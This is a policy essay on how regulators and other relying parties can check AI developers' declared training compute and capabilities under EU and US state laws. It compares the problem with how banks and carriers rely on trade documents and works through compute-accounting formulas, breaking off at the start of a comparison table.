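# Verifying developers' claims about training compute and model capabilities

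## What developers declare, and who has to rely on it

Regulators and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) models care most about how much computation a model took to train and what it can do. A declaration is a developer's statement about either of these to someone who will act on it. A relying party is anyone who acts on a declaration without checking the facts, such as a regulator who concludes from a developer's figure that a law does not apply, or a hospital that buys a model because of its published test results.

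Developers recognised the problem before any legislature took it up. In its summary of a joint study with outside researchers, OpenAI acknowledged that people outside an organisation can struggle to check whether its AI systems match its stated principles. OpenAI's concern extended to rival developers, because a developer who cannot tell whether competitors follow best practice has a reason to cut corners too. The study's ten proposals included third-party audits, secure hardware and highly precise measurement of the computing power used for a single project.

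### Compute and capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each essentially one addition or multiplication. Laws state the totals in powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s takes ten million seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

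Even specialists confuse total operations with operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expands "FLOPs" as operations per second when it describes thresholds that count a total. Anyone who receives a declaration should check for this mistake first, because training compute can't be calculated from a rate without a duration.

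Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and because it tracks capability, though loosely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* distinguishes a model's performance, meaning its error rate on new data, from its capabilities, the concrete tasks it can complete. Error falls smoothly as compute rises, but capabilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until results jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Better algorithms weaken the link further. The article cites estimates that they have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so capable models gradually come to need less compute than any fixed threshold. It concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that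 triggers a closer look.

That closer look usually means a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do under stated conditions. One well-known example, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The conditions deserve as much attention as the score. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a model may fail a task it is capable of if the testers do too little to draw the ability out. It is therefore much harder to show that a model *cannot* do something than to show that it can. Compute totals also depend on which activities the developer counts.

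### The duties that produce declarations

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly those that match or surpass the most advanced models in capability or have an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run of that size costs roughly $7 million. According to the Commission's guidance, the duties apply to models on the EU market wherever their developers are based.

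A developer whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks from when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", and requires the developer to include the information needed to show this. Because the second deadline can start before the condition is met, many notifications are forecasts, and one of the first things to ask about a notified figure is whether the developer measured or predicted it. Erben and colleagues describe six stages at which a developer might be said to know that its model will meet the condition. Infrastructure plans, three to twelve months before training, give the regulator the longest warning but the least reliable number. A figure from a completed run is exact but comes too late for prevention. The researchers favour the point at which the developer commits its resources,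 between a few days and two weeks before training begins. By then, the developer should be able to supply the cluster's specification, the expected utilisation (the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run will achieve), the estimation method and a range of durations.

Under Article 52, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This argument rests on the model's characteristics rather than its training compute, and the Commission must reject it if the developer has not substantiated it sufficiently.

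The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute figure, in which case the energy figure cannot serve as an independent check on the compute figure.

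Companies that build products on a model receive separate documentation, which must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from both sets of documents unless they carry systemic risk. Whether an open model carries systemic risk depends first on its compute, so a developer who puts the total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no standing duty to document how it calculated that number. It must still cooperate with the Commission if asked.

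The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk of a single incident, of certain kinds, causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of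 its models, by default every three months.

The transparency report must include the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, among other things. The law never requires developers to publish their training compute, even though that figure determines whether the law applies to them.

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act applies the same threshold of 10^26 operations from 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Illinois SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that large developers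 must also file disclosure statements with the state. All three state laws could be short-lived, because the federal administration wants Congress to override state rules of this type.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations, and attached reporting duties to it. According to Erben and colleagues, the order also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, and cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

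### Who relies, and why they do not look for themselves

A regulator uses a declaration to decide whether a model falls under the stricter rules, whether to grant a developer's request for an exception, and where to assign its small staff. Under the EU act the authorities may demand documents and must keep them confidential, so trade secrecy is a weaker obstacle than people often suppose. But the documents are still the developer's account of the run. Erben and colleagues observe that verifying the run directly would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware, and about three quarters of data centres lie outside Europe. The regulator may also have more models than it can examine closely. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

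A cloud provider, which rents out the chips, must decide whether to take on a customer, whether to keep serving it and, where the law imposes know-your-customer duties, what to report about it. The provider has to count chips and hours to bill the customer, but it may not be able to see what the chips compute, because customers can encrypt their data and contracts commonly restrict what the provider may look at. A provider can therefore know that ten thousand chips ran for two months and have only the customer's word for what they were doing. In some cases, as Erben and colleagues point out, the provider and the developer belong to the same company, so the provider's word adds little to the developer's.

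Auditors and customers have less access to the evidence. An auditor decides whether to endorse a conclusion, but sees only what the terms of its engagement allow. A customer deciding whether to build a product on the model can test its behaviour through the developer's interface, within the limits of its budget and its staff's skill, but can't learn anything reliable about training that way. In the EU, such a customer also relies on the developer's documentation to meet its own legal duties, so the developer's errors carry over into the customer's compliance.

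Members of the public who read a Californian transparency report see even less, because SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore consult the original later, but this does not help a reader who has to make a decision now.

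### Incorrect declarations and incomplete ones

Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated form and quantity, and complete if it lists all the material the state should have declared. A declaration can be correct about every site it lists and still be incomplete because the state holds material at an undeclared site.

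Erben and colleagues make the same distinction for AI without using the nuclear terms. A developer may under-report the compute of a model it has declared, or it may never declare the model at all. A sceptic can check an under-reported figure against the developer's other figures or somebody else's records. If the model was never declared, there is no figure to check, so the search has to start with who controls enough chips to have trained such a model, or with an employee who comes forward.

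Whether an omission makes a declaration false or only incomplete depends on what the declaration claims to cover. If a developer leaves months of reinforcement learning out of a model's compute total, that total is wrong even if the developer's list of models is complete. Capability claims are riskier to rely on. A developer that runs eleven evaluations and publishes only the ten reassuring ones has stated nothing false, and a reader who checks all ten will find them correct.

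Completeness is harder to check under SB 53 because outsiders cannot establish which developers ought to be declaring. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) reported that, by outside analysts' estimates, a few models had crossed 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says that no current model meets the threshold. Both cannot be right about the same models, and without published figures a reader has no good way to choose between them. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

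A declaration can also be correct and complete and still leave a dangerous model outside the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below California's threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Verification can't fix this problem because the flaw is in the threshold.

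### "Trust but verify"

The main dispute over SB 53 is how much checking a disclosure law needs. Defenders of SB 53 describe it as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill. The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a government which regulates early may entrench rules that do not work, while one which waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper therefore favours a law that first generates evidence. Under such a law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose their reasoning while government bodies verify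 their claims.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI says enforcement will have to wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the suspicions of the state's Attorney General, and expects it to reach only fairly egregious cases. In response to the law's defenders, ARI also quotes a warning from their own founding document that transparency alone is insufficient and that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

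The statute supports ARI on the central point, since no clause lets an official enter a data centre, order a test or demand training logs. An earlier version required third-party audits, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The remaining provisions work mostly after the fact. They protect whistleblowers whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and they ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties for violations. The ban exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and it does not mention compute.

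The Carnegie paper partly concedes the point when it says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Some of its writers are also defending their own work, since Singer was a lead writer of the state report and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led it. The paper's better argument is that disclosure should come before audits. A state that has never collected developers' risk assessments does not yet know what an auditor should look for, and a published statement backed by a penalty gives later investigators something to hold a company to. ARI would presumably reply that, in the meantime, the only account on file is the one companies wrote themselves. Illinois, the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, will not begin to test that alternative until 2028.

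## How banks and carriers rely on documents about goods they have not seen

Banks that finance international trade routinely act on written statements about goods their staff will never see. They manage this by limiting what they promise. Under a letter of credit, a bank agrees to pay a seller who presents specified documents, whatever the state of the goods. The bank spends a few days checking that the documents match and leaves the buyer to find out whether the goods are any good.

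### One shipment of copper

Suppose a cable maker in Hamburg buys 100 tonnes of copper from a seller in Chile for $1 million, including insurance and freight. The seller wants assurance of payment before shipping, and the buyer does not want to pay for metal that may never leave Chile. The buyer therefore asks its bank to issue a letter of credit for $1 million in the seller's favour. The letter sets a last date for shipment and lists the documents the seller must present to be paid: an invoice, a bill of lading, an insurance certificate and an inspection certificate from a named surveyor. It also adopts the usual rulebook, the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600.

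The seller packs the copper into four containers, 25 tonnes in each, and hands them to a shipping line, which issues the bill of lading. This is a receipt for the cargo and evidence of the terms of carriage, and whoever holds it can claim the goods at their destination. The surveyor inspects the copper and signs a certificate. An insurer covers the shipment for $1.1 million, because the ICC's rules require cover of at least 110% of its value unless the letter of credit sets another figure. The seller must present the documents within 21 days of shipment, and the bank has up to five banking days to examine them. If the documents comply, the bank pays the seller $1 million. The buyer repays the bank, receives the bill of lading and collects the copper in Hamburg.

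The bank holds the documents as security until the buyer repays it. *The Fraud Rule in the Law of Letters of Credit* (2001), an Australian law journal article, describes this arrangement as a pledge. If the buyer goes bankrupt, the bank can sell the copper, and it would lose $100,000 if a hurried sale brought in $900,000. If the buyer is bankrupt and the containers hold stones, the bank loses the full million. A bank therefore has some interest in whether the goods exist, even though it does not want to inspect them.

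### What the bank examines

Four articles of the ICC's rules define the bank's job. Article 4 separates the letter of credit from the sale, so the bank pays even if the cable maker complains that the seller still owes it money from last year. Under Article 5, banks deal with documents, not the goods or services behind them. Under Article 14, the bank decides from the documents alone whether they appear "on their face" to comply with the letter of credit. Article 34 relieves the bank of responsibility for whether any document is accurate or genuine and for whether the goods exist.

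The bank mostly looks for contradictions. Under Article 14, details in different documents need not be identical, but they must not conflict. An invoice for 100 tonnes conflicts with a bill of lading for 80, and a shipment date after the last permitted day conflicts with the letter of credit. A trained clerk can find these conflicts at a desk without knowing anything about copper. The bank may ask the buyer to waive discrepancies. To refuse the documents, it must send the seller one notice, listing every discrepancy, by the end of the fifth banking day. If it misses the deadline, it loses the right to object.

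If the bank examines the documents with reasonable care and pays, the buyer has to repay it even if a document later proves to be forged. The Singapore courts treat this as settled law (*Beam Technology (Mfg) Pte Ltd v Standard Chartered Bank*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2002). The buyer chose the seller and the list of documents, so it bears the risk of those choices.

Some lesser-known provisions matter more to whoever writes such a list. If a letter of credit requires the copper to be 99.99% pure but names no document to show it, the bank must ignore the requirement. If it requires a "quality certificate" without specifying the issuer or contents, the bank accepts any document that appears to serve as one and does not conflict with the others. Words such as "independent" and "competent" exclude only the seller as issuer, so the seller's sister company could sign the "independent" certificate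 and the bank could not object. The word "about" before a quantity allows a difference of up to 10% either way. The letter has to be drafted carefully because the bank can only compare the documents it receives with what the buyer asked for.

### False documents and the fraud exception

If courts applied these rules without exception, a seller could ship rubbish and still be paid as long as the papers were in order. The leading American case on this problem is the New York Supreme Court's *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941). Two buyers had contracted to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow, and Schroder issued a letter of credit to pay for them. According to the complaint, Transea filled fifty cases with cow hair and rubbish, put them on a steamship and obtained a bill of lading that described them as bristles. One of the buyers, Chester Sztejn, sued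 to stop payment. Chartered Bank, which was collecting the money for Transea, asked the court to dismiss the case because the papers matched the letter of credit.

The New York Supreme Court judge refused to dismiss the complaint. At that stage he had to assume it was true, so he ruled on what follows from such a fraud, not on whether Transea committed it. He left disputes about poor quality to the buyer and seller, since letters of credit would be of little use if banks had to settle them, but he treated deliberately shipping no bristles at all as a different matter. He also relied on the fact that Schroder had heard of the fraud before paying and did not want to pay. On the facts alleged, Chartered Bank was only Transea's collecting agent. If an innocent party had bought the right to payment in good faith, Schroder would have owed it the money even if the goods were rubbish.

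Some legal writers wanted to go further and let a bank refuse payment because the goods were inferior. *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required*, an article in an Oxford law journal, reports that modern commentators have rejected the idea. It would again involve banks in the disputes over goods that Article 4 keeps them out of.

English law limits the fraud exception according to who knew of the falsehood. In *United City Merchants*, a letter of credit required shipment by 15 December 1976, but the cargo was loaded on 16 December. An employee of the loading brokers, who acted for the carrier, deliberately dated the bills of lading 15 December, and the sellers presented them without knowing that the date was false. The bank heard about the problem and refused to pay. In May 1982 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the bank had to pay. A solicitors'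 association case note, LCCSA's *United City Merchants (Investments) Ltd & Ors v Royal Bank of Canada* (1982), states the rule that the exception does not extend to a fraud in which the seller took no part. The bills still entitled their holder to claim real goods in Peru. Lord Diplock left open what should happen if a third party's forgery had made a document completely worthless.

The English Court of Appeal took up that question in *Montrod* (2001), a dispute over a $500,000 letter of credit for frozen pork. Barnes (2002), in *2002 LC Case Summaries*, explains that Montrod, the London firm financing the purchase, had insisted on an inspection certificate bearing its own signature so that no payment would be made until it signed. The Russian buyer assured the German seller that it had authority to sign for Montrod, and one of the seller's employees signed the certificate in good faith.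 This safeguard failed because the bank could check only that a signature was there, and everyone agreed that the papers complied on their face. The buyer then disappeared. The court found no fraud by the seller and refused to create a separate exception for worthless documents that a seller presents honestly.

A year later the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed. The case concerned a letter of credit for $277,500 of electronic components, which required an air waybill, the air-freight counterpart of a bill of lading. The waybill came from "Link Express (S) Pte Ltd", a company that did not exist. The judges held that a bank may refuse to pay even an honest seller if it establishes, within the time for examining documents, that an essential document is forged and void, though it has no duty to investigate. But they did not decide the case on that ground, because the buyers had told the sellers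 to use Link Express. They sent the parties to trial over whether a document can be a forgery when it comes from the entity the buyer nominated.

American law is harder on sellers than English law. Barnes points out that under the US commercial code, a seller's ignorance is no defence when somebody else is responsible for fraud or forgery in a required document. English law gives sellers more certainty of payment, but it makes somebody pay for documents that everyone now knows to be false.

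### What carriers do about facts they cannot check

The shipping line in Hamburg's copper trade can count four containers and check them for dents, but it cannot reasonably unseal them and test the metal. The bill of lading still has to describe the cargo, because otherwise nobody would lend against it.

The UK Supreme Court noted in *Fimbank Plc v KCH Shipping Co Ltd* (2024) that almost all international carriage by sea comes under either the Hague Rules, a 1924 convention, or their amended version, the Hague-Visby Rules. Article III of the Hague-Visby Rules divides responsibility for describing the goods between the shipper, who hands them over, and the carrier. The shipper states in writing the goods' identifying marks and either the number of packages, the quantity or the weight. If the shipper asks, the carrier must put these details on the bill of lading, but it may leave out any that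 it has good reason to suspect are inaccurate or has no reasonable means of checking. The shipper guarantees the accuracy of the details to the carrier and must compensate it for any loss that errors cause.

This guarantee applies only between the shipper and the carrier. Suppose a bill of lading records 40 bundles of copper without qualification, and a later buyer pays for the cargo in good faith but receives only 30. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, the carrier cannot avoid liability to that buyer by proving that it loaded only 30. It has to compensate the buyer and then claim the loss from the shipper, who may by then have no money. Carriers therefore have a strong reason to avoid vouching for things they have not seen.

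Carriers use phrases such as "said by shipper to contain" to describe goods they have not seen. A bill of lading might list four sealed containers by number, "said by shipper to contain 40 bundles of copper". The carrier has confirmed the containers but attributed the contents to the shipper. The ICC's rules let banks accept this wording. Banks also insist on a "clean" transport document, which means only that it carries no note of damaged goods or packaging. A clean bill of lading from a reputable line can therefore lack any independent evidence that the containers hold copper. A buyer who wants such evidence also needs a certificate from a surveyor who was there when the seller packed and sealed the containers.

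The old Hague Rules also gave shippers a reason to declare the value of their goods accurately. LegalGuide.ie's *Hague-Visby Rules* quotes the provision, which capped the carrier's liability at £100 per package unless the shipper had declared the nature and value of the goods before shipment and had them entered in the bill of lading. A shipper that declared nothing could therefore recover little if the ship sank, and one that knowingly overstated the value risked recovering nothing, because a deliberate misstatement released the carrier from liability.

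The rules on weight are stricter, because a container much heavier than declared can bring down a stack or unbalance a ship. Since July 2016 the international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, has required shippers to declare a "verified gross mass" for each packed container. The shipper can weigh the whole container after packing it. Or it can weigh all the contents, including pallets and packing material, and add the weight of the empty container, using a procedure that the national authorities have approved. For one of the copper containers, 25,000 kilograms of metal, 200 of packing and 2,200 for the container itself might add up to 27,400. The shipper may not estimate the weight, and a container without a verified figure may not be loaded onto the ship.

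The rule works well partly because the port can itself weigh any container whose declared weight it doubts. But this checks only the weight, so 25 tonnes of stone declared as copper would pass.

### Qingdao and Hin Leong

In 2014 lenders began to suspect that the same metal at Qingdao, a port in eastern China, was backing several loans. A Chinese trading group, Dezheng Resources, had borrowed against stocks of aluminium, alumina and copper. Its lenders relied on warehouse receipts, in which a warehouse keeper confirms that it holds certain goods for a certain party. A borrower who obtained several receipts for the same metal could pledge it to several lenders. The American bank Citigroup and the commodity trader Mercuria went to court in London over roughly $270 million of financing tied to metal at Qingdao and a second port, Penglai.

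A lender that had sent somebody to the warehouse a year earlier might well have found the metal there. Its receipt would have described the stock correctly but would not have shown that other receipts existed for the same metal. Visiting the warehouse cannot reveal those receipts, because they are in other lenders' files. A single register helps if it records each lot, allows only one claim on it, and is kept by someone the borrower does not control.

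The fraud at Hin Leong Trading, one of Asia's largest oil traders until it collapsed in April 2020, required no oil. The Singapore High Court decided the appeal in the criminal case against Hin Leong's founder, Lim Oon Kuin, in *Lim Oon Kuin and another matter v Public Prosecutor* (2026). The case concerned invoice discounting, in which a bank advances a seller the money its customer owes, less a charge, and waits for the customer to pay. According to the judgment, Hin Leong had to submit a signed request, the sales contract, the invoice and a document showing delivery to draw on this facility at HSBC. The delivery document could be a bill of lading or an inter-tank transfer certificate, which records that oil has moved from one storage tank to another.

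Hin Leong submitted such papers for two sales of oil, to China Aviation Oil and Unipec, and HSBC paid out $111,683,939. The trial court found that both sales were "complete fabrications", according to the Singapore Police Force's *Founder of Hin Leong Trading Convicted for Cheating and Instigating Forgery* (2024). The forgeries were simple. Seatrade Maritime's *Founder of Singapore's Hin Leong faces second forgery charge* reports allegations that, for one of the sales, an employee forged an email from Hin Leong to China Aviation Oil and the company submitted it with a transfer certificate to obtain more than $56 million. The certificate purported to come from UT Singapore Services, which operates a large oil terminal.

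Hin Leong wrote the request and the invoice. Only the certificate should have drawn on an outsider's knowledge, and HSBC received it through Hin Leong. Comparing the documents could reveal little, because the same people had prepared them to agree. HSBC could have learned from either supposed customer that there had been no sale, and from the terminal that there had been no transfer. Even a genuine certificate would have deserved some caution, because the Lim family owned part of the terminal. The terminal would still have counted as an "independent" issuer under the ICC's test, which excludes only the beneficiary.

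The fraud came to light when Hin Leong ran out of money. By then it had concealed $800 million in trading losses, according to the ICC (2024). Singapore Law Watch's *All eyes on Hin Leong founder OK Lim's appeal* reports that the liquidators concluded the company had been insolvent since the financial year that ended in October 2012. Its lenders had therefore kept accepting its documents for more than seven years while it was insolvent. GTR's *Hin Leong founder jailed over fraud scandal that shocked Singapore* reports that court-appointed managers later found forged documents "on a massive scale".

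The lenders have not recovered all their money by suing the people responsible. Lim and two of his children consented to a judgment of $3.5 billion against them and were bankrupt by December 2024, according to CNA's *Hin Leong oil tycoon OK Lim gets jail term cut in appeal*. HSBC's unrecovered loss on the two fabricated sales was still $85 million in March 2026, according to The Business Times' *84-year-old OK Lim's jail term cut by 4 years to 13.5 years*. The High Court upheld Lim's conviction that month. In July prosecutors dropped the remaining 127 charges, Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Remaining cheating charges against O.K. Lim withdrawn*.

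### Why the system mostly works

Most letters of credit involve real goods and end with everyone paid. False documents that go unnoticed are hard to count, because a buyer whose cargo arrives in good condition has no reason to question the date on the bill of lading. But banks keep issuing letters of credit, and they would presumably have stopped if Hin Leong were typical.

Banks and carriers can rely on these documents partly because they normally come from several businesses, each with something to lose. A shipping line that signs for cargo it never received may have to pay for it, and a surveyor's business depends largely on its reputation. Separate issuers still make mistakes, sometimes about the same shipment. In *Niru Battery Manufacturing Co. v. Milestone Trading Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 2004), the seller obtained a false bill of lading and inspectors certified that the goods had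 been loaded. The courts had to decide whether the inspectors owed the buyers a duty of care.

The bank also relies on the documents less than it seems to. In the bristles case, the New York Supreme Court observed that banks issue letters of credit mainly on the buyer's credit standing, with the goods as additional security. If the Hamburg bank pays against forged papers, it still has a claim on a cable maker whose accounts it has studied. The bank's promise is narrow enough for a clerk to fulfil, and the buyer bears most of the risk of fraud. The buyer can manage that risk better because it chose the seller and can ask the seller's other customers about it. The buyer will also open the containers within weeks, so a seller who wants another order has to ship copper.

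Hin Leong got past several of these protections. HSBC lent to the party that wrote the documents, so when the fraud came out, its main debtor was the fraudster and the supposed customers owed nothing. The banks' long acquaintance with Lim seems to have made things worse. He had founded the company in 1963, as ABC News' *A Singapore oil magnate faces prison in a major fraud case* notes, and even the prosecutors called him a legend of Singapore's oil industry. A trader with that record could expect banks to be less suspicious of its papers than of a newcomer's. Other lenders are still in court over similar trades. Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law's *Sham transactions and letters of credit in commodity sales* describes a 2024 judgment as the latest in a series of Singapore cases in which banks try to recover money paid under letters of credit.

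### A compute declaration as a set of shipping documents

The roles in the copper shipment carry over to AI without much strain.

| In the copper trade | For a compute declaration | What this party can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and shipper | Developer | The whole training run, though it has an interest in the answer |
| Carrier | Cloud provider or data-centre operator | How many chips the developer used, and when |
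| Inspector | Outside evaluator or auditor | Whatever its terms of engagement let it examine |
| Bank | Regulator, or another relying party with a decision to make | That the right documents have arrived and do not conflict |
| Buyer | Customers and the public | Very little, although they bear much of the loss |

Suppose a developer tells a European regulator that its model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator that followed the banks' practice would also require a signed statement of when training started and ended, and a usage record from the cloud provider showing the type and number of chips and the dates of use. It would name the provider and have the record sent directly, since Hin Leong's forged certificate reached the bank through Hin Leong. It would also reject figures qualified by "about", which banks read as allowing a 10% tolerance.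 Under that reading, "about 9.5 × 10^24" could mean anything from 8.55 × 10^24 to 10.45 × 10^24, a range that includes the threshold.

The regulator could then look for conflicts without any engineering. If the developer states that training ended on 31 March, but the provider's record shows the same cluster busy for the same customer until 30 April, the developer should be able to explain the extra month. There may be a good explanation, such as work on a different model. The provider could also borrow the carrier's wording and certify "10,000 chips, from 1 March to 30 April, said by the customer to be training model X". This would be useful, and more honest than certifying the training compute, because the provider cannot see what the chips are doing. A provider could also follow the rule on container weights and refuse to start a very large job until the customer had signed a forecast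 of the job's compute, using a method that the provider accepts.

But a seller wants to show that goods exist, and a carrier can confirm that it received them, whereas a developer just below a threshold wants to show that it used no more compute, which no single provider can confirm. Three cloud companies could each hand over an accurate record of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model, and a regulator who saw only two of the records would put the total at 8 × 10^24 instead of 12 × 10^24. This is closer to Qingdao than to Hin Leong, because each record is correct and the problem is how many there are. The remedy is also similar: a register that counts every block of chip time once, across all providers. No developer could compile one alone, and competitors would have to trust whoever kept it.

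The cable maker opens its containers within weeks and finds out whether the bill of lading was false. A finished model does not show how many operations went into training it, so a false figure can go undetected for years unless records survive or an employee talks. The prospect of repeat business therefore does much less to keep developers honest, because customers cannot distinguish a developer that understates its compute from one that tells the truth.

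A provider is also less independent than a carrier when it belongs to the same company as the developer. The ICC's definition of "independent" would accept a record from a developer's parent, so a regulator would need a stricter definition. The regulator's request would also need to specify what to include in a compute total, because two honest developers can otherwise report different totals for the same work. The copper trade avoids this problem because everyone in it agrees on what a tonne is.

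The largest difference is in what happens when the relying party is wrong. The Hamburg bank can disclaim responsibility for the truth of the documents because it has a solvent customer to repay it. A regulator that leaves a dangerous model under the lighter rules has no such customer, and the loss falls on people who never saw the documents.

A regulator also has less reason to give the developer the benefit of the English rule in *Montrod*. Courts protect the honest seller with a worthless document because sellers ship their goods in reliance on the bank's promise and need to know they will be paid. A developer that honestly passes on a provider's false record has not given up any goods in reliance on the regulator's acceptance. It may have made plans, and it may deserve to escape a penalty, but it has no comparable claim to keep a classification that rests on a false number. The regulator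 can therefore reserve the right to reopen its decision whenever the error is discovered, without a five-day limit.

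## Stating a training-compute figure and cross-checking it

A developer can calculate training compute from the model, by multiplying its size by the amount of text it was trained on, or from the chips, by multiplying their number, speed and running time. Both calculations describe the same training run, so anyone who receives both can compare them without seeing the run. The comparison catches careless mistakes, but it does little to expose a developer who chose the total first and then picked inputs to match it.

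### The two formulas

The calculation from the model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the values that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words that the model reads during training). Erben and colleagues explain that the six comes from adding two steps. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

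In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should include only these active ones. The formula also leaves out a usually minor amount of computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of less than 7%.

The calculation from the chips is:

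C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum in FLOP/s. It depends on the number format, because a chip can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of this peak that the run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps. Time is in seconds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

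A fictional developer, Brenner AI, trains a language model with 200 billion active parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Brenner rents 8,192 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reaches 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in about 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days. Brenner can therefore declare a figure 16% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and support it with two calculations.

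### What belongs in the total

Brenner's figure covers only pre-training, the long run over general text that gives a model most of its abilities. Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on what other compute Brenner has to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, contain the EU's rules on this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the date as 18 July 2026, which may be a misprint, but the discrepancy is a good reason to ask a developer which version it followed. The AI Act's first substantive amendment, in July 2026, left the underlying duties in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

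As a general rule, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower test that counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to count nearly all the compute they used on the project.

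Suppose Brenner had earlier trained another model of the same size on 2.5 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It used this older model to write 2 trillion tokens of practice problems with solutions, and kept the best tenth to train the new one. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training, so writing the problems took 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Brenner used another 1.4 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Failed runs used 1.5 × 10^24.

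| Brenner's work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Commission's guidelines | Joint Research Centre study | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
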